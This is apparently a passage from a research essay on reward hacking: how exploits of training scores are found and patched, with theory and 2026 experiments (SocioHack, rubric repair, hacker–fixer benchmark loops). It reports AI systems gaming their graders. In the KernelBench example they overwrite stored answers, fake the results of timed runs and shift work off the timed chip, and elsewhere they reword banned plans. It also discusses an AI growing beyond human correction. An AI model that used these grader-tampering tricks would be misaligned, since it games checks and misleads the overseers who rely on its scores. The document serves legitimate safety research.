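Suppose one unit of search, such as a day of computing, finds loophole *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and people close every loophole as soon as the search finds it. After *t* units, loophole *i* is still open with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵗ, which is close to exp(−*p*ᵢ*t*) when *p*ᵢ is small. The expected number of new exploits in the next unit is therefore about

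*r*(*t*) = Σ *p*ᵢ exp(−*p*ᵢ*t*)

Most of the risk comes from loopholes with a *p*ᵢ near 1/*t*. Loopholes that are easy to find add little to this sum because people have almost certainly closed them already, and very obscure ones add little because the next unit of search will almost certainly miss them.

Now let the probabilities be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on without end. The sum then comes to about 1/(*t* ln 2), or 1.44/*t*:

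| Units of search so far | Loopholes closed, on average | Chance of a new exploit in the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 1 in 7 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 1 in 69 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 1 in 690 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.3 | 1 in 690,000 |

Each doubling of the total search turns up about one more exploit, because each loophole is half as likely to be found as the one before it. The patching never finishes, but new exploits become arbitrarily rare as the search continues.

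Suppose people patch exploits for 1,000 days while an optimiser searches at one unit a day. By the end, a new exploit turns up about once in 690 days, and the job looks finished. Then they switch to an optimiser that searches a thousand times as fast. On its first day it does as much searching as the old one did in 1,000 days, and it finds about one new exploit. It finds another over the next two days and another over the four days after that. After 1,000 days it has found about ten, half of them in the first month, and new exploits have finally become as rare as they were before the switch.

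A long period without new exploits under the old optimiser is therefore poor evidence about the first day with the new one. But the model doesn't support the claim that a more capable optimiser finds exploits faster than people can patch them, because after a busy first week people have plenty of time to write ten patches. The danger is the harm each exploit does before someone patches it, which may be very little in a test run and a lot in a system that people already depend on.

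These results depend on how the probabilities tail off. If there were only ten loopholes, each with a probability of 1/100, the chance that any was still open after 1,000 units would be less than 1 in 2,000, and the faster optimiser would almost certainly find nothing. If the probabilities were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the first 1,000 units would reveal about 55 exploits, and increasing total search a thousandfold would reveal about 1,700 more. After only ten units, this last case looks much like the one in the table, since each produces about four exploits. The histories of evolved systems rarely include more than two or three rounds of patching, so we can't tell from them how the probabilities tailed off in those systems.

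### The same curve in software testing

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) derived a more general version of this result for ordinary software bugs in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. They wanted to explain why, after *t* random tests of a large system, the chance that the next test fails falls only as *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant, even though a single bug's chance of surviving those tests falls exponentially. E. N. Adams first measured the *k*/*t* decline in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems.

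Their explanation is that a large program has many bugs that cause failures at very different rates, and the bugs' exponential curves add up to *k*/*t*. The worked case above has a *k* of 1.44. Under this law, a program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs about 10,000*k* hours of testing. Brady and colleagues argue that this reliability is the best anyone can expect from that much testing, and that customers will usually see worse.

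Adams's data also give some idea of which tail is realistic. Among the more common bugs, he found larger numbers with each halving of the failure rate, much as with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16. Among the rarer ones, he found roughly equal numbers in each halving, as with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. If loopholes in a score follow the same pattern, the early rounds of patching will be discouraging and the later ones will settle into one exploit per doubling.

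The IBM data therefore show only weak depletion. The failure rate kept falling, but the number of bugs removed grew only logarithmically with the amount of testing, so most of the rare ones remained. People ran into these bugs by accident, and security holes may be distributed differently because attackers search for them deliberately. To measure depletion directly, researchers could run a much stronger bug-finding tool on software that people have patched for decades, and record how quickly the rate of new discoveries falls as each bug is fixed.

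### Where the assumptions break

The *k*/*t* law holds only if the tests keep drawing on the same distribution. Brady and colleagues give a practical example of a change in distribution. A debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns and passes the software to another tester, who often finds several important bugs quite quickly. The first team had removed the bugs that its own tests were likely to hit and left most of the others.

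A more capable optimiser may be like the second tester. Suppose an exploit takes three correct steps in a row. An optimiser that gets each step right one time in a hundred finds it once in a million attempts, while one that gets each step right half the time finds it once in eight. The stronger optimiser is 125,000 times as likely to find this exploit on a given attempt, but only 50 times as likely to find a one-step exploit. Running the weaker optimiser for longer is then a poor substitute for testing with the stronger one. However, a stronger optimiser may also be able to do the intended task, which makes an exploit less advantageous.

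Patches can also open new loopholes. To allow for this in software, some researchers have assumed that 100 corrections remove a net 85 bugs. At that rate, removing ten loopholes takes about twelve patches. If the average patch opened one or more new loopholes, as Lenat thought the 1982 *Traveller* rules had done, the patching would never end. New loopholes may also come from sources other than patches. When Brady and colleagues applied their equations to a species in which mutations keep appearing, the failure rate became *k*/*t* plus a constant, so it never fell below the rate at which new defects arose. The same would be true if developers kept adding to a set of training tasks.

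The model assumes that people notice every exploit. Suppose they notice only one in ten, at random. Loopholes then stay open longer, and exploits are ten times as common as in the table. But people notice only a tenth of them, so the number they record still falls as 1.44/*t*, and their records look the same as those of a team that notices every exploit.

A structural fix helps against a stronger optimiser because it also removes loopholes that nobody has found. In the worked case, a fix that closed nine in ten of the open loopholes, whether easy or hard to find, would make new exploits ten times rarer. Patching loopholes one by one would take ten times the total search to achieve the same reduction. After the structural fix, a thousandfold stronger optimiser would find about one new exploit instead of ten. An ordinary patch gives almost no such protection, since it closes a single loophole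 that the weaker optimiser had already found.

### The nearest unblocked strategy, premise by premise

The loopholes so far have been unrelated. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on the nearest unblocked strategy implies that loopholes come in clusters, so closing one leads the optimiser to a similar one.

The argument depends on the system searching for whatever scores highest. A commenter called Paul objects that nobody sensible will build an AI that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of penalties, because such a design "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky replies that he expects advanced systems to maximise something over a rich set of options sooner or later, even if their designers meant to avoid it. Developers have since moved some way towards the design Paul dismissed. They train language models on explicit scores and close the exploits round by round, as MiMo-V2.6's developers did.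 But reinforcement learning strengthens actions the policy has already tried and doesn't compare every possible action, so after a patch it may never reach a neighbouring exploit.

It also needs a domain with too many similar options for anyone to list. Arbital gives the example of people who respond to a new law by doing something that barely complies with it. The replacement needn't be similar in every respect, though, as Eurisko's fast, unarmoured second fleet showed. Designers can also shrink the domain. Yudkowsky suggests letting an AI choose only among kinds of plan that people have approved, instead of everything except what they have banned. However, an approved list also excludes good plans that nobody has thought of.

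Another premise is that the designers can't state exactly what they want. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules is extremely complicated, and a few examples wouldn't teach a system where its boundary lies. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of "low-value", so examples labelled as unwanted would leave gaps. It's less clear that this applies to a system that already grasps the concept well and needs only a few corrections. People can measure how many corrections a flawed score needs.

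The last premise is that the AI keeps getting more capable after each patch. In the entry's story about happiness and drugs, the programmers make six patches, each of which works for a while. After the sixth, all seems well. The AI then becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains directly.

The argument depends mostly on this ending. If people lose the ability to patch, one serious loophole is enough for a bad outcome, even if new exploits had become rare. If they keep it, the argument implies only a series of repairs, short or long. The entry grants that the story could end well if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and letting them edit its goals, but advises against relying on this.

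### Scores that no policy can hack

Patching could stop for good if it produced a score that no optimiser could exploit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when such a score exists. They call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

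Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse job above a better one, even though it gives no reward for the kitchen.

The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and bedroom, while another cleans all three rooms but skips the attic one time in ten. The first robot's proxy reward and true value are both 2. The second has a lower proxy reward, 1.9, but a higher true value, 2.9, so ranking the robots by proxy reward puts the worse one first.

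Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The same is true if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. With a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither ranks them exactly as the true reward does nor treats them all as equal, though nobody may know how to find it.

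A series of patches will therefore almost never remove every conflict between the score and the designers' wishes, but an optimiser won't necessarily find the conflicts that remain. The definition counts every pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently, however unlikely a search is to reach either one. It even counts a robot that washes dishes when it could have solved climate change, because the true reward would rate solving climate change above clean dishes. In terms of the model above, the theorem shows that some *p*ᵢ remain, but not that any of them is large. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest weighting each conflict by how likely a search is to find it.

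They conclude that designers should limit either the policies available or the amount of optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) calculate how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, a reward learned from *M* comparisons between answers guides a policy that may move only a distance *K* from where it started. (*K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The possible gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

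√min(log *M*, *K*)

Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation stops producing true improvement and may do harm. Raising *M* from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the *K* that the feedback can support, but increases the possible gain by only about 40%. Picking the best of *n* answers requires a *K* of roughly log *n*, so the amount of feedback has to grow about as fast as the search. Similarly, hours of testing have to grow with the hours of trouble-free running that people want.

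The formula fitted well when Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a much larger model in place of the human judge. However, their proof assumes that people choose the comparisons without knowing the answers' quality. Someone who patches a score violates this assumption by looking specifically where the optimiser has just gone wrong.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

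Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) turned that kind of patching into an algorithm in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They start with a flawed reward written by a person and a *reference policy*, which might imitate a few human demonstrations. The true reward must equal the flawed one plus some correction *g*, so repairing the reward means learning *g*. Each round works as follows:

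1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Record attempts by this policy and by the reference policy.
3. Ask people which attempt is better in pairs made up of one from each.
4. Fit *g* to all the answers collected so far, add it to the original reward and start again.

Many different corrections would fit the answers, so the method favours small ones that lower rewards. It keeps *g* near zero on pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. On the other pairs, it tends to lower the worse attempt's reward rather than raise the better one's. This suits rewards that score bad behaviour too highly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say is the problem in most known examples of reward hacking. The preference for small corrections weakens over successive rounds, in case the original reward was wrong in some other way.

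The paper proves two guarantees. One concerns *regret*, the true reward lost by using the policies chosen so far instead of the best one. Over *T* rounds, total regret grows no faster than about √*T*, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes a small, finite environment, a true reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and answers whose errors follow a standard statistical model. It also requires a version of the algorithm that sometimes compares other pairs of policies to learn more. The experiments left out these extra comparisons because they were impractical in the larger environments, so the guarantee doesn't cover the experiments.

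The other guarantee is that if the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The repaired reward is then unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but only for the set of those two policies. It also passes the test in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which counts a reward as hacked when optimising it gives a worse result than the reference policy.

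This second guarantee relies on strong assumptions. People must compare every pair of attempts without error, judging each attempt by how far its choices fell short of the best available, and the repaired reward must agree with all their answers. The proof doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing. If the reference policy is poor, a policy that is at least as good can still be poor.

The experiments used four simulations: pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. A computer made between 361 and 6,241 comparisons per round, depending on the simulation, using the true reward with some random errors added. After two rounds, the method did better than every rival in three of the simulations and tied with one rival in traffic. By the end it had matched or beaten them all, and its policies were better than the reference policy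 in every simulation. Starting from a random reference policy made little difference, but starting from a random reward did, because the method then had nothing useful to correct.

The tomato grid shows why the choice of comparisons matters. The flawed reward counts tomatoes that look watered, and standing by a sprinkler makes them all look that way. One rival method compared only attempts by the policy trained on the flawed reward, and in all of them the robot headed for the sprinkler. In the better attempts it passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward for that route, and the robot never explored the other half of the grid. Comparing these attempts with those of a policy that watered some tomatoes let the repair method avoid this problem.

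Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide the main evidence about a stronger search. In a further test, they trained new policies on the finished rewards for longer than they had during the repairs. Results stayed as good or improved for pandemic restrictions and traffic, but eventually got worse for insulin. The researchers advise training for the same number of steps as during the repairs. A repaired reward may therefore be reliable only up to about the amount of optimisation used during the repairs.

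These results show that a few corrections can repair a flawed score, at least in small simulations with a well-informed judge. However, each round started again from the reference policy in three of the four simulations, and from random weights in the tomato grid, so no policy carried a learned exploit into the next round.

### Whether more capable agents exploit more

The three simulations other than the tomato grid come from experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true one. Giving an agent a larger network, longer training or finer control over its actions could lower its true reward. Across an agent's attempts, the two rewards usually rose and fell together even where optimising the proxy did harm, so a designer who checked only whether they were correlated would have missed the problem.

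The five cases where the true reward fell are a mixed group, though three involve traffic. In the insulin case, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used the same simulator with health as the true goal and cost as the flawed proxy. Greater capability helped in an Atari game. Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and so scored more points in the game itself.

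Later studies of language models differ on whether larger models exploit their rewards more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which tabulates earlier findings, includes one experiment in which policy size made little difference and another in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model hacked its reward 8% of the time, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did so 45–50% of the time. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite trend for models that handle images as well as text. Its largest model, with 32 billion parameters, hacked least, but still hacked its reward 11.9% of the time with an improved reward.

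The result also depends on the grader, and a good grader is hard to pick in advance. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories that other models judged. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on human-written stories than judges that answered straight away. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story-writing model reached a higher peak in quality when trained with the judge that answered straight away. In one pair of runs, the model's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, peaked at 961 with the judge that answered straight away. With the reasoning judge, it peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test was therefore a poor guide to how well it worked when a model was trained against it. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge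 differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. They measured quality with another model, trained on Reddit votes, so human readers might rank the stories differently.

Results from coding agents suggest a plausible explanation for the mixed results on model size. *SpecBench* (2026) compared how well agents did on tests they could see and on tests they couldn't. Nearly all did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap shrank as models became more capable, but it never closed. A model needs some skill to find an exploit, but with more skill it can do the task properly and has less need for one. Hacking would then be most common on tasks slightly too hard for the model.

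Two other studies fit this explanation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five leading models on text-based games and found that most hacked more as the games got harder. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of coding problems, the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less often. But the paper cautions that hacking may only have moved to harder tasks. If so, a falling rate on a fixed set of tasks doesn't show that the loopholes are running out, because developers will give more capable models harder work.

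## Experiments that patch the rules while a language model trains

Three experiments from 2026 repeatedly closed exploits while language models looked for more. In SocioHack, the model that found the exploits also trained on them. In Recursive Reward Improvement, a fixed adversary attacked the scoring rules, and another model trained on the repaired rules. No model trained in the hacker–fixer loop, but the researchers tested the repairs against models stronger than the one that made them.

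### Seventy-two rule systems

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* uses SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, the researchers took real rules, such as airline ticket terms or drug patent law, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They built another 20 around planted loopholes, then rewrote those as invented worlds to make the last 20.

Each system has a table of points. In one about social media, a plan earns a point for every 1,000 views, loses 10 if the platform removes the content and loses 100 if it suspends the account. A round works as follows:

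1. The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules, the points table and every patch so far, and writes six plans.
2. Any plan that breaks a patch gets a reward of zero.
3. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out which actions each remaining plan involves, what they lead to and how many points they earn. The model in training never sees the list of possible actions or their effects.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model's weights towards the plans with the highest reward.
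5. Gemini writes a patch in plain English for each successful exploit and adds it to the next round's prompt.

After ten rounds on the historical systems, the trained model's plans had exploited the loopholes that 61.25% of the removed amendments had closed. With the same patch procedure but no weight updates, the figure was 42.81%. The researchers conclude that the weight updates, rather than the patches alone, keep the search finding new loopholes.

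That comparison makes training look more important than it was. The researchers also had the untrained model write all 60 plans in one pass, with no new patches, and it matched 53.75% of the amendments. The growing list of bans may have hindered the untrained model. The trained model's first successful strategy in each system matched 44% on average, against 32% for prompting with patches. Little training had likely happened by then, so something else probably caused part of the gap. On the planted loopholes, training did no better than the best untrained method.

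The first strategy matters so much because one plan can match many amendments. In the airline system, a single plan matched nine out of ten. The traveller would buy a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and get off at the stopover, taking only hand luggage so that no suitcase flew on, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off the booking. The researchers had collected the loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, so the model had probably read about many of them beforehand.

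The reward also encouraged escalation. A plan that complied with the patches received

*R* = *η* + *q*

where *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how the plan's points ranked among the compliant plans in its group. The other term, *η*, was 1 if the plan beat the best score from earlier rounds and 0.5 if it didn't. A sensible plan that earned the same points every time would therefore miss the extra half point after its first success. Nor was there a separate honest task that the exploits replaced. The traveller's job was to arrive as cheaply as possible, and a gap in the ticket rules was a good way to do it, much as gaps in the *Traveller* rules were a good way for Eurisko to win.

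### A hundred rounds

The researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five of the historical systems:

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |

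New loopholes kept appearing throughout, although the best scores mostly came early. The researchers infer that patching and exploitation never reach a stable state. The growing total of loopholes is weak evidence for this, because the convergence model also predicts a growing total while new exploits become rarer.

The last column shows that in four of the five systems, no plan passed in the final round, presumably because every plan broke at least one of the accumulated patches. Reinforcement learning compares each plan's reward with the group's average, so when all the plans get zero, the model learns nothing from that round. By the end, the patches may have been stopping the search. But that wouldn't make them good patches, because the loop never checked whether an honest plan could still comply with all of them, and the drug patent system had accumulated 58.

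### Why the patches left the mechanism alone

In the drug patent and credit card systems, later plans kept the same mechanism but changed their wording to fit the patches. This worked because the patches changed only the prompt and the test of whether a plan complied. The simulator stayed the same, so each action had the same effects and earned the same points. For example, a social media plan might get its views from fake accounts. After a patch forbids fake accounts, a later plan might propose "community amplification partners". If this passes the compliance test and the simulator treats it as the same action, the plan earns the same points. Repairing the score would mean awarding points only for views by real people, so that rewording the plan would not help.

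The researchers tried one change to the points, multiplying the penalties by up to 20. This delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on how many amendments the model eventually matched. With a bigger penalty, losing an account takes away more points, but fake views still earn them.

The experiments also tested four standard ways of restraining training on three of the systems. Without them, the model matched 70% of the amendments on average. Making the model's writing less random worked best, lowering the average to 57%. Results for a single system often jumped by 20 or 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings, so the smaller differences mean little.

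The model's skill at finding loopholes carried over to rules it had not trained on. At its best point, a model trained only on the historical systems found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the systems that contained them. Banning one plan does not remove a general skill at finding gaps, just as it did not remove Eurisko's general heuristics.

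### An adversary that attacks the rubric first

In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) repaired their score before a model trained on it and again during training, whereas SocioHack never repaired its score. Their tasks were mostly medical questions with no single right answer. A language model wrote each task along with a *rubric*, a weighted list of things an answer should include and errors it should avoid. Another model scored answers against the rubric, and that score was the reward.

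To test a rubric, an adversary read it and wrote an answer that would score as highly as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The adversary's lead was

Δ = *s*(exploit) − *s*(honest)

where *s* is the score under the rubric. The rubric passed only if the honest answer was ahead by at least 0.20. Nearly 99% of the rubrics failed.

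One task was to explain how to weigh the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding for an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who had fallen several times. The answer that exploited the rubric named the standard tool for estimating stroke risk but gave the patient one point for age instead of two. It also recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without the evidence to justify it. The original rubric missed both errors. After the repair added criteria for them, the average reward for answers from the model being trained fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

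Before training, the system rewrote each failed rubric up to twice. In the main run with a 9-billion-parameter model, it did this for 2,796 tasks. The honest answer outscored the exploit on 0.1% of these tasks before the rewrites and on 33% afterwards. The adversary's average lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01. Only 22% of the tasks reached the required margin, but Dai and colleagues used the others too, reasoning that an improved rubric was better than the original. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the system kept a rewrite only if a new attack did worse against it. Some rewrites will have survived because the adversary happened to write a weak answer.

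The system continued to repair the rubric during training. It looked for cases where an answer got the rubric's top score but lost to another answer when the two were compared without the rubric. It then proposed new criteria and kept those that only the better answer met, or penalties that applied only to the exploit. After the first patch, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). A second round patched those. The experiment allowed only two rounds, so it can't show how many more would have been needed.

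The adversary had read the rubric and was trying to cheat, whereas the model in training saw only the task and its rewards. The 84% therefore measures how easily an informed attacker could get round a patch, and ordinary training would probably do so much less often.

Dai and colleagues measured the effect on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 0.424 after training on unrepaired tasks. It scored 0.506 when the system could revise its instructions for writing tasks and rubrics, and 0.533 when the adversary was also added. The adversary accounts for 2.7 of the 10.9 points gained, but each score comes from one training run, so some of that difference may be chance.

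The loop also made patches that weren't needed. Another model sorted 12,147 suspected exploits from all the runs and judged 17% of them to be at least as good as the "honest" answer. In one tax case, the supposed exploit did the sums correctly, while the preferred answer had copied a wrong threshold from a website. These false alarms rose from 19% of cases in the first half of training to 30% in the second in the finance and law runs, but stayed at 12% in the medical runs. As a loop removes the real exploits, a growing share of what it flags may be mistakes, and patching those can make the score worse.

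Individual criteria are narrow patches, but the system also kept a memo of known exploits for the model that wrote new rubrics. By its seventeenth version, the memo included advice to avoid criteria that an answer could meet by "mentioning" or "discussing" a topic, and to use specific claims that are either true or false instead. This advice is closer to a structural fix because it applies to rubrics that have not yet been attacked.

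### Tests repaired by a weaker model

Dai and colleagues kept the adversary's ability fixed. The hacker–fixer loop addresses the harder question of whether repairs made with today's models will hold against better ones. Zhong, Segal and colleagues introduced the loop in June 2026 in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes a later version. Both papers apply it to computing tasks that a program grades.

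The later version begins by separating the grader. It runs a known correct solution, notes which files the solution creates or changes, and sets up a fresh machine for grading that receives only files on that list. A cheating program can no longer replace the grader's tools. Lenat's protected code in Eurisko relied on the same idea. Up to 15 rounds of repair follow:

1. A "hacker" model reads the grader's code and gets three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task.
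2. If it succeeds, a "fixer" model edits the tests, the environment or the list of files that cross over.
3. A reviewer model rejects any edit that changes what the task requires.
4. Known honest solutions run against the edited version, and all must pass.
5. Another model tries the task honestly from scratch. If it fails, the fixer has to revise the edit.

For Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the hacker and fixer were both GPT-5.6-Luna. Three stronger models then tried to cheat on 102 of the tasks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

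| Attacker | Can it read the grader? | Original | Grader separated | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | No | 43.5 | 19.9 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 23.2 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Yes | 82.4 | 89.9 | 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 83.3 | 78.4 | 40.2 |

The weaker model's repairs helped against stronger attackers, but much less when the attackers could read the grader. Most of the benefit against attackers that couldn't read it came early. Without access to the grader, Opus 5's success rate fell from 30% to 13% in the first five rounds, then only to 12% over the next ten. With access, its success rate fell from 73% after five rounds to 63% after fifteen and was still falling at the end.

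Separation mattered most against known tricks. When the researchers gave Opus 5 a list of published exploits, it succeeded in 5% of attempts after the full procedure, but in 82% after fifteen rounds of repairs without separation, because it could still tamper with the grader.

Zhong and colleagues had reported an even better result on KernelBench, where the task is to write fast code for graphics chips. Repairs made with Gemini 3 Flash cut the attack success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to zero and that of Claude Opus 4.7 from 61% to zero. Neither attacker could read the grader. In the later experiment, Opus 5 also failed every time on KernelBench when it couldn't read the repaired grader, but succeeded in 81% of attempts when it could. A success rate of zero may therefore mean that the attackers didn't know where the remaining loopholes were.

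One KernelBench task asked for faster code to average a large array of numbers. The hacker first overwrote the stored answers with zeros and returned zeros. After the first repair, it copied the stored answers, and after the second, it altered the program that produced them. After the third, it gave correct results during the accuracy checks and zeros during the speed test. The fourth repair made the grader check the timed results too, so the hacker computed the answer once and reused it, which worked because the input never changed. The fifth repair supplied new input each time. The next three attacks failed, and the loop labelled the task "robust". Opus 5 then beat the grader by moving the calculation to the computer's main processor, because the grader timed only the graphics chip.

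The checks on each repair were essential because many unchecked repairs blocked legitimate solutions. Opus 5 completed 93% of its honest attempts on Terminal Bench before any changes, 91% after checked repairs, and 71% after unchecked ones. In one image classification task, an edit passed all 11 stored solutions but omitted from the list a file that a new honest solution needed. The new attempt revealed the omission, and the fixer added the file. To save money on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues checked repairs only against a reference solution, and nobody noticed at the time that the fixer had blocked a legitimate way of compiling code.

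The researchers also compared the loop with a single repair based on up to 15 attacks collected in advance, using the same checks on the repair. When Opus 5 could read the grader, it succeeded in 83% of attempts after the single repair and 63% after the full loop. A single repair misses exploits that become attractive only once others are closed. But the full loop also cost about $153 in model fees for the whole set, compared with $25 for the single repair, so extra computing may explain some of the difference.

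These attackers were told to cheat and had only three attempts per task. A model in training normally isn't told to cheat, but it makes many more attempts, and training makes whatever scores well more likely. After all the repairs, Opus 5 still cheated successfully at least once on 18% of the Terminal Bench tasks without reading the grader. The researchers leave the effect on reinforcement learning to future work.

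### Where exploits ran out

The experiments differ in so many ways that their success rates aren't comparable, but the differences in method help to explain the results:

| | SocioHack | Rubric repair | Hacker–fixer loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the patch changed | The prompt and the test for compliance | The rubric, and before training also the task | The tests, the environment and the files that reach the grader |
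| Who wrote it | Gemini 3 Flash | A language model with fixed weights | GPT-5.6-Luna or Terra |
| Check on the patch | None | It had to favour an honest answer over the exploit | Review, stored solutions and a fresh attempt |
| Who searched for exploits | The model in training | A fixed adversary, and the model in training | A fixed model, then stronger ones |
| Did exploits run out? | No, though few plans passed by the end | Usually not after one patch, and the loop stopped at two | Sometimes for the weaker model, less often for stronger ones |

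SocioHack's exploits lasted because the score continued to reward them. In the other two experiments, patches changed the score itself, and exploits earned less reward or became harder to carry out, although many remained. Only the hacker–fixer loop tested its patches thoroughly enough to distinguish those that fixed a task from those that made it impossible.

A single patch can also be enough during real training. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a set of tasks for language-model agents, describes an agent that learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which caused the model grading them to pass them by mistake. The researchers added a check on output style, and the hacking stopped in later runs. The exploit had affected only search tasks, where success normally required one action, so the agent may have had few other exploits to find.

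### Bigger models and better graders

None of these experiments made the model in training larger as the patches accumulated. SocioHack came closest by repeating its ten-round runs with four other models. Each matched between 46% and 52% of the amendments, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did as well as the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, varied both the model and the grader but didn't patch anything. Every 25 training steps, they took the rubric criteria that the grader had newly counted as met and asked three stronger models whether the answer really met them. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, all three rejected 39% of these criteria on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. The rise was about the same whether the trained model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

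The grader made far more difference. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share of false credits stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't grow. It gave about a seventh as many false credits in total as the other grader. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, such as passing an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, in similar proportions.

Model size may matter mainly up to the point where a model can work out what its grader will accept. In the coding experiment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, visible hacking appeared only in models that also showed under direct questioning that they could reason about the grader. The models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained may all have been past that point.

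Training can also matter more than size. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a sibling model with additional reinforcement learning. It warns against inferring an effect of scale by comparing different models, because their training, prompts and tasks usually differ too.

A better grader is still limited by its rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare a model trained with the better grader against the same model before training. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness.

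## Repairing the coding tasks on which models are trained

Most coding tasks use tests instead of a rubric. A program runs the tests on the code a model has written, and the model gets a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Developers build thousands of these tasks from the public histories of software projects. The tasks closely resemble the ones GenProg worked on and have some of the same faults.

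### From a bug report to a reward

Each task starts from a bug that somebody has already fixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually turn such a bug into a task. They copy the project's *repository*, which holds its code and a record of every change (*commit*), and set the copy back to the version just before the fix. The model gets this version and the *issue*, a written description of the bug. It can read and edit files and run commands. When it finishes, a program runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of these tests fail on the old version and pass with the original fix.

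*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a system that builds coding tasks automatically. The system splits a code change made by developers into the fix and its accompanying tests, then checks that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. For *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi repeated this check eight times per task to remove tests whose results varied from run to run.

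The tests that must start passing correspond to GenProg's negative tests, and those that must keep passing to its positive tests. But GenProg could only rearrange existing statements, while a language model can write new ones and use the command line to look for the answer. When the model gets a reward for a wrong fix, training also makes the behaviour that produced the fix more likely.

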